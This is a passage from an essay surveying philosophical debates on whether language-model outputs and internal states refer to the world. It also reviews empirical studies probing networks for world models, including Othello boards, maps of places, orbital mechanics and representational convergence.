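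Koch replied in 2025 that a model's design can replace the intention. Developers build models to continue the patterns of past use, which provides the continuity Kripke wanted, at least for proper names and natural-kind words. Pepp dropped the requirement of an intention in the same year, arguing that people sometimes refer involuntarily and that mechanical repetition can pass a reference on. This seems right for a name with one bearer. For an ambiguous name such as "Paris", the surrounding text often shows whether the sentence is about the city in France or the one in Texas, but not always.

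Inheritance also can't explain every case. Lederman and Mahowald point out that a model can draw a picture out of keyboard characters and then name its parts. Nobody has used those names for those things before, so there is no reference to inherit. They suggest that a model may have the necessary intentions if crediting it with beliefs and intentions is the most workable way to explain what it does. Pepp suggests a more basic ability to have a particular thing in mind.

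If a model's words can inherit the reference of ordinary names from human writing, its sentences can be true or false. A model might write "Mill Lane is the best route for a wheelchair", which perhaps nobody has written before, and the wall blocking the lane would make it false. The sentence could be true or false even if nothing inside the model was about the lane. Lederman and Mahowald start from the view that models are a cultural technology whose outputs derive their meaning from the human writing they were trained on. On that view, the sentence's connection to Mill Lane is borrowed, like that of the line on the old map.

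Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, apply externalism to a system that doesn't write sentences. In their invented example, a neural network called SmartCredit gives Lucie a score of 550, and her bank turns down her mortgage application. She asks what makes the number an assessment of her creditworthiness. Looking inside the network doesn't help, because with other training data the same program could have ended up predicting people's favourite films. Cappelen and Dever look to the system's causal history, in which programmers trained it on millions of old cases until its scores came close to those of human credit assessors. But this history seems to fit two interpretations. The score could be about whether Lucie will repay, or about what a human assessor would have said about her.

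### Five things called grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière's *The Vector Grounding Problem* appeared in its final form in February 2026, almost three years after the first draft. It asks about a model's internal states as well as its sentences. A language model processes vectors purely by their numerical values, so how could a vector be about a lane, except in the eyes of someone who interprets it that way? Part of the difficulty, they think, is that researchers use "grounding" for five different things:

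- Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing it is about, as "Paris" is connected to the city.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects a word to sights, sounds and movements. "Football" might go with the look of a pitch and the movement of kicking.
- Relational grounding connects a word to other words, such as "bachelor" to "unmarried" and "male".
- Communicative grounding is the work that speakers do to reach a common understanding, for instance by asking someone to rephrase an unclear remark.
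- Epistemic grounding connects language to a store of information. The early medical program MYCIN compared a patient's symptoms with a set of stored rules.

They argue that only referential grounding answers the question. They object to relying on sensory states because these are only further representations, and the same objection applies to other words and to entries in a database. Communication doesn't help either, because it relies on what the speakers' own representations are already about.

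*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) says that the published version also counts direct contact between sensors and the world as sensorimotor grounding. The argument above doesn't rule out that kind of grounding, because light from a real dog reaches the camera. If cameras are neither necessary nor enough for reference, a positive account of what reference requires has to explain why.

### Flies, pellets and functions

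Coelho Mollo and Millière base their account on teleosemantics, the family of theories in which a state's content depends on the function that selection has given it. The usual example is a frog that shoots out its tongue when a fly crosses its view and certain cells in its eye fire. The same cells fire at a small pellet. But frogs have these cells because the cells helped their ancestors catch flies, which are food, unlike pellets. The cells' function is therefore to detect flies, and when they fire at a pellet they misrepresent it.

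Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for referential grounding. The first is that a system's internal state stands in a suitable causal relation to something in the world, so that the state carries information about that thing. The second is that evolution, learning or training selected the state for carrying that information.

Language models meet the first condition indirectly, through the people who wrote the training text. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention that even the arrangement of a text partly reflects the world, since stories tend to report events in the order they happened, as in "Veni, vidi, vici". Many of our own connections to the world also run through other people. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, for example, but we can still think about it.

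They admit that the first condition is easy to meet, because causal connections are everywhere. The second is harder, since training seems to select a model's states only for predicting tokens. They reply that predicting tokens may be only the immediate function. A heart's immediate function is to contract, and by contracting it circulates the blood. Similarly, a state might help predict tokens by tracking something in the world.

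### Training for accuracy

Their main argument is about the training that follows next-token prediction. One method they discuss is direct preference optimisation. A person compares two answers to a question and chooses the better one. The training program then adjusts the model to reduce this loss:

L = −log σ(β[log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − log(π(b)/π₀(b))])

Here a is the chosen answer and b is the rejected one. π(a) is the probability the model now gives to a, and π₀(a) is the probability it gave to a before this stage. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model keeps to its earlier behaviour. At the start both ratios are 1, so the bracket is 0, σ gives 0.5, and the loss is about 0.69. The loss falls as a becomes more probable relative to b than it was at the start.

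Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine people who choose between answers solely by how much truth each contains. When a rater who knows about the wall marks down the Mill Lane directions, training favours whatever internal states help the model give accurate directions, and it favours them because they carry information about the streets. On a teleosemantic theory, carrying that information then becomes their function. The model can still make mistakes, but a state that indicates the lane is open when it is closed now counts as failing.

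Grindrod objects that this stage of training is too marginal to determine whether a model's outputs mean anything, since models are already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that being impressive and having meaning are separate matters, since a simple animal can have states that are about its surroundings while a system with remarkable outputs may have none. Their answer seems correct, but it oddly implies that a short final stage of training could give a model states that are about the world while barely changing its outputs.

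A more serious difficulty is the one that Lucie's credit score raised. If the people who compare the answers all rely on the old map, they will choose the Mill Lane directions, and the formula will reward the model for giving them. As long as the raters are right, states that track the lane earn the same reward as states that track what raters believe about the lane. A defender can answer that raters who have checked the lane approve of an answer because of how the lane is, so the lane helps explain why the state survived training. That reply works for facts the raters have checked, but it is much less convincing where they guessed or chose the answer that sounded more confident.

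Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that next-token prediction may sometimes be enough by itself to connect words to things. There are far more possible descriptions than situations, so a network that works out the situation can predict many different sentences more efficiently than one that memorises them separately. They expect this argument to hold only in limited domains. The best evidence for it comes from small networks trained on records of board games.

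On this account, two identical models can differ in content because their histories differ. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained model whose random starting weights happen to match a trained model's exactly. They conclude that its states represent nothing, because it has no history that could make some of its outputs correct and others mistaken. Yet the two models would give the same directions to the station and respond identically to news about the wall. So on this theory, knowing that a model has content isn't enough to predict how it will behave when the world changes.

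### Why a camera is not enough

CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions, was trained on many pictures of dogs. But Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that its states refer to dogs, because its training rewarded it only for pairing pictures with the right text. This doubt is in tension with their argument about prediction. If tracking the situation is an efficient way to predict sentences, tracking dogs might also be an efficient way to match pictures of dogs with captions about them. They would need to explain why the efficiency argument applies to predicting sentences but not to matching pictures with captions.

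Their stronger example is SayCan, a robot system from 2022 in which a language model breaks an instruction into steps and a separate controller carries them out. Nobody trained the language model further on whether the robot succeeded. If the robot drops a cup, nothing in the language model changes, so attaching it to a body has given it no new connection to cups. They also think a body is unnecessary, because a model trained on text can get the right history from people's judgments of its accuracy.

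Some robot models are trained differently, in a way that connects perception with successful action. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π models in their 2026 reflections on their paper. In these models, some internal states survive training because they help the robot choose actions that work, which gives the robots a better claim to referential grounding than CLIP has. Yet π0 failed whenever someone moved the target object far enough from its usual place, so even if its states are about the object, that was not enough for the robot to find it.

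Coelho Mollo and Millière also raise the possibility that a network's states have contents that match no human concept, because its training was so unlike a human life. It may then be a mistake to ask whether a given state means "lane". The state could be about some feature of the world that helps with prediction but people have never had a reason to name.

### Borrowed selection

Cojocariu argues in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (2026) that the problem remains unsolved. He accepts that text carries traces of the world and that training is a genuine process of selection, but objects that a language model isn't selected through its own dealings with the world. A frog that keeps snapping at pellets goes hungry, so the frog's own dealings with flies decide whether its detector survives. A language model gets its reward from a rater who has dealt with the world herself and who scores a piece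 of text by comparing it with her beliefs. The model deals only with her verdicts on text. Teleosemantics was built on cases like the frog's, and Cojocariu thinks it loses its force when one system does the representing and another supplies the contact with the world.

The formula for preference training supports his description. It contains the probabilities of two answers and a record of which one someone chose, but no term for the lane.

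Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that a connection through other people is still a connection. A pupil who learns about uranium only from books and a teacher who marks her essays still has beliefs about uranium. Cojocariu's best answer would be that the pupil understands the books through things she has experienced, such as handling metal and being ill. Harnad likewise holds that anyone who learns words from definitions needs some experience of this kind. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves call a model's complete dependence on people a substantial difference from the biological case. But someone still has to show why complete dependence destroys content when partial dependence doesn't, since the point about borrowed selection doesn't show this.

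Some training also does not depend on a rater's opinion. If a program runs the code a model has written and rewards the model when the code works, success depends on what the computer does. Cojocariu's objection is weaker there, although the facts involved are about computers, not lanes.

He also distinguishes causal ancestry from causal coupling. The frog's cells are coupled to the fly, since they stop firing when it leaves. Real fires are among the distant causes of a language model's weights, because people who had seen fires wrote about them, but putting out a fire doesn't change the model. The distinction is sound, but coupling can't be necessary for representation in general. Historians kept thinking about Napoleon after he died, and Smith's super-sunflower was interesting because it kept turning while the sun was hidden. Coupling matters more for noticing that a thing has changed than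 for representing it.

Cojocariu thinks grounding begins before language. A cat stalking a mouse is already connected to the mouse, and a child knows cats from encountering them before she learns the word. When she learns it, the word attaches to the connection she already has. He concludes that no test in language can distinguish a grounded system from an ungrounded one that has mastered language well enough. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept a version of this, because their accidental copy of a trained model would pass every test that the trained model passes.

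### Going round the problem, or never meeting it

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models don't solve the symbol grounding problem but circumvent it, by exploiting content that people have already grounded. Floridi had also helped to set the strict condition that Steels's robots would have failed. The new paper compares two routes from a question to a set of claims about the world. On one route, a person consults reliable sources and interprets them. On the other, she asks a model and interprets its output. If h is her situation, the model's answer is sound when

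P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

P_AI(h) is the set of claims a person takes from the model's answer, and P_human(h) is the set that an idealised, well-informed person could draw from the sources. A hallucination is a claim in P_AI(h) that is missing from P_human(h). The person also has an arrow directly from her situation to the world, representing perception and experience, which the model lacks.

By this definition, a hallucination is an unwarranted claim, whether or not it is false. If every source that counts as reliable still shows Mill Lane open, a model that recommends it isn't hallucinating, even though a wall now blocks the lane. Floridi and colleagues explicitly accept such cases. Answers that are sound in their sense can therefore be only as up to date as the sources.

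The framework also deals neatly with ambiguous questions. Suppose a pedestrian and a driver both type "How do I get to the station?" If the model can't tell them apart, it is safe only when it keeps to claims that are warranted for both of them:

P_human(pedestrian) ∩ P_human(driver)

This framework helps explain when to rely on a model, but it can't settle whether the model's own states are about anything. It deliberately leaves out the workings of the network, and its last step is the user's interpretation, so by definition the output has meaning only once a person has interpreted it. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that models depend on content people have grounded, but they argue that this doesn't prevent the models' states from having content of their own, just as our reliance on physicists doesn't prevent us from having thoughts about uranium.

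Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, thinks that the symbol grounding problem never applied to language models. He traces it to the computational theory of mind, which holds that thinking is the manipulation of symbols in an inner language and so has to explain how those symbols get their meaning. For natural language, he argues, the problem arises only on questionable theories of meaning. He sees no good reason to think that a neural network contains an inner language, so he concludes that there are no ungrounded symbols to worry about.

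Gubelmann favours a pragmatist view, on which words get their meaning from the norms people follow in using them. A model can learn the regularities that result when people follow those norms. He therefore sees no limit in principle to how well models can perform on language tasks, and little evidence so far that a lack of grounding holds them back. He still denies that models understand meaning.

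Harnad's original wording does presuppose symbols, so Gubelmann has a point against those who apply it unchanged. But one can ask what a state is about without assuming it is a symbol in an inner language. For example, people still disagree about whether the cells in the frog's eye represent flies, even though those cells aren't words. This is why Coelho Mollo and Millière restated the problem for vectors. Gubelmann could avoid their version by denying that anything inside a network represents the world, but that would need a separate argument.

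### Paris and Paris, Texas

Rhee accepts much of the externalist picture but thinks its account of reference is too simple. Philosophers often treat reference as a single link between a word and a thing, but nobody can inspect such a link in another person's mind. We judge that someone is talking about Paris because she can distinguish it from Paris, Texas, connects it with the Louvre, draws sensible conclusions about it and accepts correction if she calls it the capital of Germany. Rhee calls this organised set of abilities a referential profile. Human profiles also draw on perception, memory and feeling, which language models lack. He proposes that models may have a derivative kind of profile, spread across many numbers and activated in different ways by the context of a conversation.

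A person who knows Peano's name and almost nothing else is a problem for this view. Her profile of him is nearly empty and partly wrong, yet she still refers to him. A rich profile therefore can't be what makes each speaker's word refer, although the profiles of other people in her community may help keep the name attached to Peano. The example of the two towns is also a problem, since matching profiles could belong to different lanes. Rhee can reply that he means to extend the theory of historical chains, not replace it. The chain would then explain which city a word is about, and the profile would explain how well a speaker can talk about that city.

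Taken this way, the profile is the more useful notion for testing a model because it comes in degrees and researchers can examine its parts separately. For example, a model might distinguish the two cities perfectly but still repeat an error about one of them after being corrected.

### Talking about a place that has changed

Cojocariu imagines settlers who take an Earth-trained language model to Mars. The meanings of their own words soon change. "Heavy" describes different things because gravity is 0.38 of Earth's, "storm" comes to mean dust instead of rain, and "outside" means a place where people die without a suit. The model may still suggest that they step outside for fresh air. Cojocariu compares the model to a map of Earth carried to Mars, "connected to nothing underfoot".

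The Mars example can support the opposite conclusion, that the model's words do refer to things. The model's advice is dangerous because "outside", in that conversation, refers to what is actually beyond the airlock. If the word referred to nothing, the advice would be meaningless, and nobody could call it wrong. Cojocariu also says that the model's associations would begin to shift only when it was later trained on the settlers' own writing. That is true of the model's weights, but its answers may change as soon as the settlers tell it they are on Mars.

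Externalists designed their theory to allow for speakers who are ignorant or mistaken. A man who left town thirty years ago still refers to Mill Lane when he tells his grandson that it is the quickest way to the station. A new wall across the lane has made his advice false, but the advice is still about Mill Lane. He would refer to the lane just as successfully if he had heard about the wall and forgotten it, or refused to believe it. To reach the station, however, his grandson needs to know more than which lane he means.

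## Searching networks for models of the world, 2021 to 2026

A world model is an internal structure that mirrors the states of some part of the world and how they change. A person giving directions to the station, for example, needs something like a map of the town. Some game-playing agents of 2026 write their world models down as they play, so anyone can read them. In an ordinary network, a world model would be somewhere among thousands of unlabelled numbers, so researchers need indirect ways to find it.

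### A board inside a list of moves

Board games suit this search because the researcher knows the true state of the game. In 2021 Toshniwal and colleagues trained language models on records of chess games, and the models predicted legal moves very accurately, as if they were keeping track of the pieces. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues looked for a representation of the board inside a network. They chose Othello, which two people play with black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between it and another of the player's own discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. The record of a game lists only the squares where players placed discs, so working out a disc's present colour means following every later move that might have flipped it.

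The network was a small transformer with eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square except the central four, which are full from the start. Li and colleagues trained it to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. Memorisation can't explain this. They also trained a network on data that excluded every game beginning with one opening move, and it still made illegal predictions only 0.02 percent of the time on games it had never seen.

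They then trained probes on the network's internal vectors. A probe is a small separate program that learns to predict a fact from those vectors, in this case whether a given square is black, white or empty. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47 percent of the time. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the numbers in a vector, was wrong at least 20 percent of the time, not much better than the roughly 27 percent for an untrained network. A probe with one extra layer had an error rate of 1.7 percent at the network's best layer, compared with about 26 percent for the untrained network.

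The linear probe had failed partly because of how the researchers described the board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe works if it is trained to predict whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than whether the disc is black or white. So a failed probe doesn't show that a network lacks a world model, because the researcher may have looked for the right facts in the wrong terms.

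### Changing the state and watching the behaviour

A successful probe, by contrast, can find information that the network never uses, just as a tree's rings record its age without the tree using that record. Even the untrained Othello network carried some information about the board, since traces of the input survive in almost any network. So a probe alone can't show that a network represents anything.

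Li and colleagues therefore changed the internal state to see whether the predictions would follow:

1. They give the network part of a game and record which next moves it predicts.
2. They pick one square, say E6, where the probe reads a white disc.
3. They adjust the network's internal vector x until the probe reads a black disc there. The rule is x ← x − α ∂L/∂x, where L is the probe's loss measured against the altered board and α is a small step size.
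4. They repeat the adjustment in every later layer, because those layers also take in information from earlier moves, which would partly undo the change.
5. They let the network finish and compare its predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

The predictions changed to match the altered board, even though the recorded moves still implied that the disc on E6 was white. This is good evidence that the network uses the information the probe reads, at least for predicting legal moves.

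Othello also leaves out the hardest part of answering to the world, because the list of moves determines the whole position. A network that follows the list correctly can't be wrong about the board. In a town, the council can wall up a lane before anyone records it, so a network that follows the records correctly can still be wrong about the streets.

### Maps of places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for an actual map inside Llama-2, a family of language models that Meta released in 2023. They fed the models tens of thousands of names, such as "Caspian Sea" and "Fenway Park", and saved the internal vector at the last token of each name. They then fitted a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude, or a date for people, works of art and headlines. Fitting means choosing the weights W that minimise

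‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

Each row of A is the saved vector for one name, and Y holds the true coordinates or dates. The second term discourages large weights, and λ controls how strongly. The R² values below measure how well the probe predicts for names not used in fitting, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than the overall average.

| Names | How many | R² for the largest model |
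|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.89 |
| News headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.75 |

A more flexible probe did hardly any better, which suggests that the information was already in a simple form.

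Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that the map could have come from the probe rather than the model. Suppose the model only records which country each place is in. The probe could learn from its training examples to add the latitude of central France whenever the "France" signal is on, and the latitude of central Japan for the "Japan" signal. It would then score well on world places, although nothing in the model represents France as nearer to Spain than to Japan.

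Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving out one country at a time while fitting the probe. For each place, they measured error as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own prediction was, so guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was left out. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but not in exactly the right place. In New York, leaving out a borough raised the error from 0.26 to 0.43, close to guessing. They called the evidence from this test weak, which seems right, since the model might record larger regions that cross national borders. They also found individual units whose activity follows location or date, and used simple interventions to check that the model relies on them.

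Other researchers have since reused their data with more flexible tools. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026), for example, fits curved paths and surfaces to a small Llama-2 model's representations of the release dates and American places.

These maps are evidence against the idea that a language model contains only loose associations between words. But they show where things are according to the training text. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that such a map is not a model of how the world changes.

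### What a network learns from a few examples

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, proposed testing for a world model by examining how a network learns, without looking inside it. A foundation model is one that people adapt to many tasks after its main training. Vafa and colleagues reason that a foundation model with a world model should use it when learning something new from a few examples. A few examples always leave many answers open, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to settle on some of those answers over others. For example, most people continue 2, 4, 6 with 8, although countless other rules also fit.

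Their simplest case is a walker on a line of five positions. The walker starts at position 1, and the input lists its steps, with R for right and L for left (a third symbol means staying put). The lists "R" and "RRL" both end at position 2, while "RR" ends at position 3. The test goes as follows:

1. Train a network to predict the next step in many such lists.
2. Give each position a random label, 0 or 1.
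3. Train a copy of the network further on 100 lists with their labels.
4. Record the labels that the copy predicts for other lists.
5. Repeat with new random labels, for 100 copies in all.

A network that works with positions should give "R" and "RRL" the same label every time, whatever the label is. It should not systematically give "R" and "RR" the same label. Vafa and colleagues measure these two properties with

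R-IB = E[1(m_D(x), m_D(x′)) | φ(x) = φ(x′)]

D-IB = 1 − E[1(m_D(x), m_D(x′)) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)]

m_D(x) is the label that a copy trained on dataset D predicts for input x, and φ(x) is the true state, here the walker's position. The function 1(a, b) equals 1 if a and b are the same and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over datasets and pairs of inputs. R-IB is therefore how often inputs in the same state get the same prediction, and D-IB is how often inputs in different states get different predictions.

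Here is an invented case with four copies:

| Copy | "R" (position 2) | "RRL" (position 2) | "RR" (position 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

"R" and "RRL" agree in three copies out of four, so R-IB is 0.75. "R" and "RR" agree in three copies, and "RRL" and "RR" in two. With five agreements in eight comparisons, D-IB is 1 − 5/8, or 0.375. A perfect learner would score 1 on R-IB but only about 0.5 on D-IB, because two random labels match half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both are necessary because a network that always answered 0 would score perfectly on R-IB.

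On the five-position line, every network they trained predicted a legal next step every time, but on the rescaled measures the transformer scored only 0.48 for treating the same position consistently and 0.68 for telling different positions apart. The LSTM, an older design that reads its input one step at a time and carries a running summary forward, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

In Othello, the transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9 percent of the time, and its two scores were 0.70 and 0.62. A transformer that had never seen a game and learned the same small tasks from scratch scored 0.71 and 0.84. By these measures, training on 20 million games had not taught the network to rely on the state of the board when learning those tasks.

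Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group together boards that allow the same next moves. When they trained one to reconstruct the whole board, it often got squares wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. This is consistent with how the networks learned, because the loss for predicting the next move penalises illegal moves but does not train a network to separate two boards until their legal moves differ.

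The finding is compatible with the earlier probe results. An error rate of 1.7 percent over 64 squares is about one wrong square per board, and even if a probe can recover the board from a network, the network won't necessarily rely on the board when it learns a new task from 100 examples. Other results from Vafa and colleagues suggest that the network had useful information about the board and could use it with enough training. When they trained transformers on much more data to identify which player had more discs, the one that had first learned to predict moves was right 96 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for one that started from scratch.

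### Five laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues' best-known experiment asks whether a network can get from Kepler to Newton. Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would go. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the masses m₁ and m₂ of the two bodies and the distance r between them:

F = G m₁m₂/r²

G is a constant. The same law also applies to falling apples and tides, about which an ellipse says nothing.

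A transformer with 109 million weights learned to predict the next position of planets from 10 million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets. The positions were turned into tokens by dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins. The model's predictions were extremely accurate on new solar systems, with an R² above 0.9999.

In Newton's theory, the state of a planet consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues made up 100 small tasks whose answers depended only on this state, and trained a copy of the network on each. The copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

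They then trained the network to predict the force itself. For our own solar system they supplied the true force at 1 percent of the points, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor. Next they used a larger set of simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They did this for five samples of the network's predictions and got five different formulas. One was

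F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which doesn't contain the distance at all. As a check, they gave a very simple learner the true states and ran the same search on its predictions, and the search found Newton's law all five times.

The strange formulas show that the network's predictions of force follow no single law, and certainly not Newton's. The network doesn't necessarily contain five false laws of gravity, though, because symbolic regression returns some formula for any set of numbers.

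In a smaller test, Vafa and colleagues gave three language models of 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without saying what the values represented. Most of the models' predictions for the other positions were poor. Much stronger models have since replaced all three. A model that has learned Newton's law from textbooks may still not recognise it in unlabelled numbers, so the test shows little about whether these models could have applied the law if asked to.

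### Kepler or Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had set up the network. They found that three changes together gave a different result.

The first concerns space. Once coordinates become tokens, bin 3,500 and bin 3,501 start out as unrelated as "horse" and "station", and the network has to learn that they are neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that the original network had learned this only roughly. A circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds, and a network can't compute distances, let alone forces, without accurate positions. Using fewer bins helps, but Liu and colleagues preferred to feed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers, so that nearby points are close from the start.

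Using ordinary numbers instead of tokens caused a second problem. The network fed its own predictions back in to predict further ahead, and small errors soon sent the predicted planet into the sun or out of the system. Adding random noise to the past positions during training, while keeping the true next position as the target, taught the network to tolerate small errors. It then predicted better than a network trained on tokens.

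Even after both changes, the network didn't learn Newton's law. When it was given 100 past positions, linear probes recovered the size and shape of the ellipse from its internal states almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, but recovered the force less well, with an R² of about 0.9. Liu and colleagues concluded that the network predicts as Kepler did, by fitting an ellipse to the past positions and continuing the curve.

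The third change was to let the network see only the two most recent positions. The results then reversed, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. A standard approximation shows why two positions are enough. If r(t) is the planet's position at time t and Δt is a short interval, then

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last curves the path according to the acceleration a(t), which is due to gravity. A network given only two points has too little of the curve to fit an ellipse easily, so computing the acceleration works better.

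This convincingly explains why the original network failed, but it doesn't fully answer Vafa and colleagues. Liu and colleagues gave every sun the same mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position, whereas the masses varied in the original experiment. They also measured success with probes, which can show that the force is readable from the network, but Vafa and colleagues had asked whether the network would rely on the force in a new task.

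The network that fitted ellipses also predicted more accurately over long stretches, because 100 noisy points determine a curve more precisely than two do. Training for accuracy alone would therefore favour Kepler's method. Liu and colleagues got a network to use Newton's method by withholding information, and they based the amount they withheld on the form of the law, which they already knew.

The choice would matter if something unexpected happened, such as a collision that knocked the planet onto a new orbit. Two observations later, the network given two positions would have only positions from the new orbit and should follow it, while the other network would still have 98 positions from the old ellipse. Liu and colleagues expect networks that learn the mechanism to do better outside their training data, and a simulated collision would test this directly.

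### How a word comes to depend on its surroundings

In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2026, first released in October 2025), Wu, Ma and colleagues followed small networks through training to see when a word starts to depend on the scene around it. They used transcripts of young children talking with adults, which include notes about what is happening, such as "takes book from mother". They gave every word two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech, so at the start of training "book" in a note and "book" in speech had no more in common for the network than "book" and "dog".

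After training, they gave the network a note saying that a child had asked for a new book, followed by the child's words "I love this", and looked at the probability of the spoken word "book". They compared it with the probability after a note about a toy. The measure, over 100 common nouns, is

G = E[log(P(word | matching scene)/P(word | other scene))]

If a network gives "book" a probability of 0.02 after the matching note and 0.005 after the other note, the ratio is 4 and its logarithm is about 1.4. A G of zero would mean the scene makes no difference.

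G rose steadily in transformers. At first it was largest for words that most often appeared in both notes and speech close together, as expected from simple association. Later this relationship weakened while G kept rising, so the network had learned something more general than which tokens go together. The LSTM showed almost no effect. It has to compress everything it has read into one running summary, whereas a transformer can look back at a particular earlier token.

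Wu and colleagues then found where this happens. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which move information between tokens. In a 12-layer network, about seven heads, mostly in the middle layers, carried information from the scene word to the position where the network predicts the spoken word. Switching them off raised the average surprisal (−log P) of the right word from 4.77 to 5.62. If the logarithm is natural, this cuts the word's probability by more than half. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads made no difference.

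The scene in this experiment is still text that an adult typed, and Wu and colleagues accept that the result can be seen as tying symbols to other symbols. Their second experiment used photographs, which were turned into vectors by a separate network trained only on images. They tested the effect by digitally replacing the object in the picture. The effect was smaller, but similar heads appeared, and, as before, switching them off made the right word less likely. These heads can reasonably be said to meet Coelho Mollo and Millière's two conditions for referential grounding, at least for what the picture shows.

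### Do networks converge on one picture of reality?

In the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that different networks develop similar internal states. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) sets out their three reasons for this. First, the more tasks a network has to handle, the fewer internal structures will work for all of them. Second, larger networks are more likely to find such a structure. Third, networks favour simple solutions, and larger networks favour them more strongly.

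The evidence comes from comparing vision networks with language networks. Researchers show the pictures from 1,024 image-caption pairs to a vision network and give the captions to a language network. If the vision network puts a photograph of a horse close to one of a zebra, does the language network put their captions close together too? One measure, mutual nearest neighbours, takes the k closest items to each item in both networks and calculates how much the two lists overlap:

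mKNN = (1/n) Σ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)|/k

N_X(i) and N_Y(i) are the lists for item i in the two networks, and n is the number of items. With k = 10 and n = 1,024, unrelated networks would overlap by about 1 percent. Other measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare the similarities between all pairs of items. Huh and colleagues found that agreement rose as the language models became more capable.

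Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that size alone can raise similarity scores between networks. More capable networks tend to be both wider and deeper, and each can raise the score. A wider network describes each item with more numbers, and with only about a thousand items, some of those numbers will line up by chance. A deeper network has more layers, and researchers usually report only the best match between any two layers, so comparing 32 layers with 24 gives 768 chances of a high score.

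To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, and repeated the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best layers. This gives a threshold τ that chance alone rarely exceeds. The corrected score is

(s − τ)/(s_max − τ)

or zero if s, the original score, is below the threshold. A score of 0.5 out of a possible 1, with a threshold of 0.4, becomes about 0.17.

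Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. When they measured similarity with CKA, its correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and most of the upward trend disappeared. When they compared nearest neighbours instead, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are becoming more alike in which things they place close together, but not in how far apart they place them.

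In September, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replied that agreement isn't confined to close neighbours. It linked all 1,024 items into a single tree with the smallest possible total distance, and compared which links two networks shared. After the same correction, this overlap also grew with capability. When the lengths of the shared links also had to match, agreement fell sharply, to about 5 percent of its original level under a fairly strict requirement.

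Their result about distances supports Gröger and colleagues. The tree is less independent of near neighbours than it sounds, because it always links each item to its closest neighbour, and those links make up at least half of the tree. So it is not surprising that the tree scores and the neighbour scores correlated almost perfectly across the 204 pairs.

### What agreement between networks would show

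Suppose three models are each wrong about one street in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong about the same street only once in a thousand, so their agreement is strong evidence. If they all learned from the same old guidebooks, they may all be wrong about the same streets, and then asking the second and third adds nothing. Large language models learn from heavily overlapping text, so their agreement is closer to the second case.

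Agreement between a vision network and a language network is stronger evidence, because photographs and sentences tend to be misleading in different ways. The two sources still aren't independent, because people decide what to photograph and what to write about, and some of the vision networks in these comparisons, such as CLIP, learned from captions. Ramidi and Scharp accept that the networks share a structure and trace it to human experience. Things that people encounter together appear together in pictures, and the words for them appear together in text. The structure is therefore causally linked to the world, but only to the parts that people notice and record.

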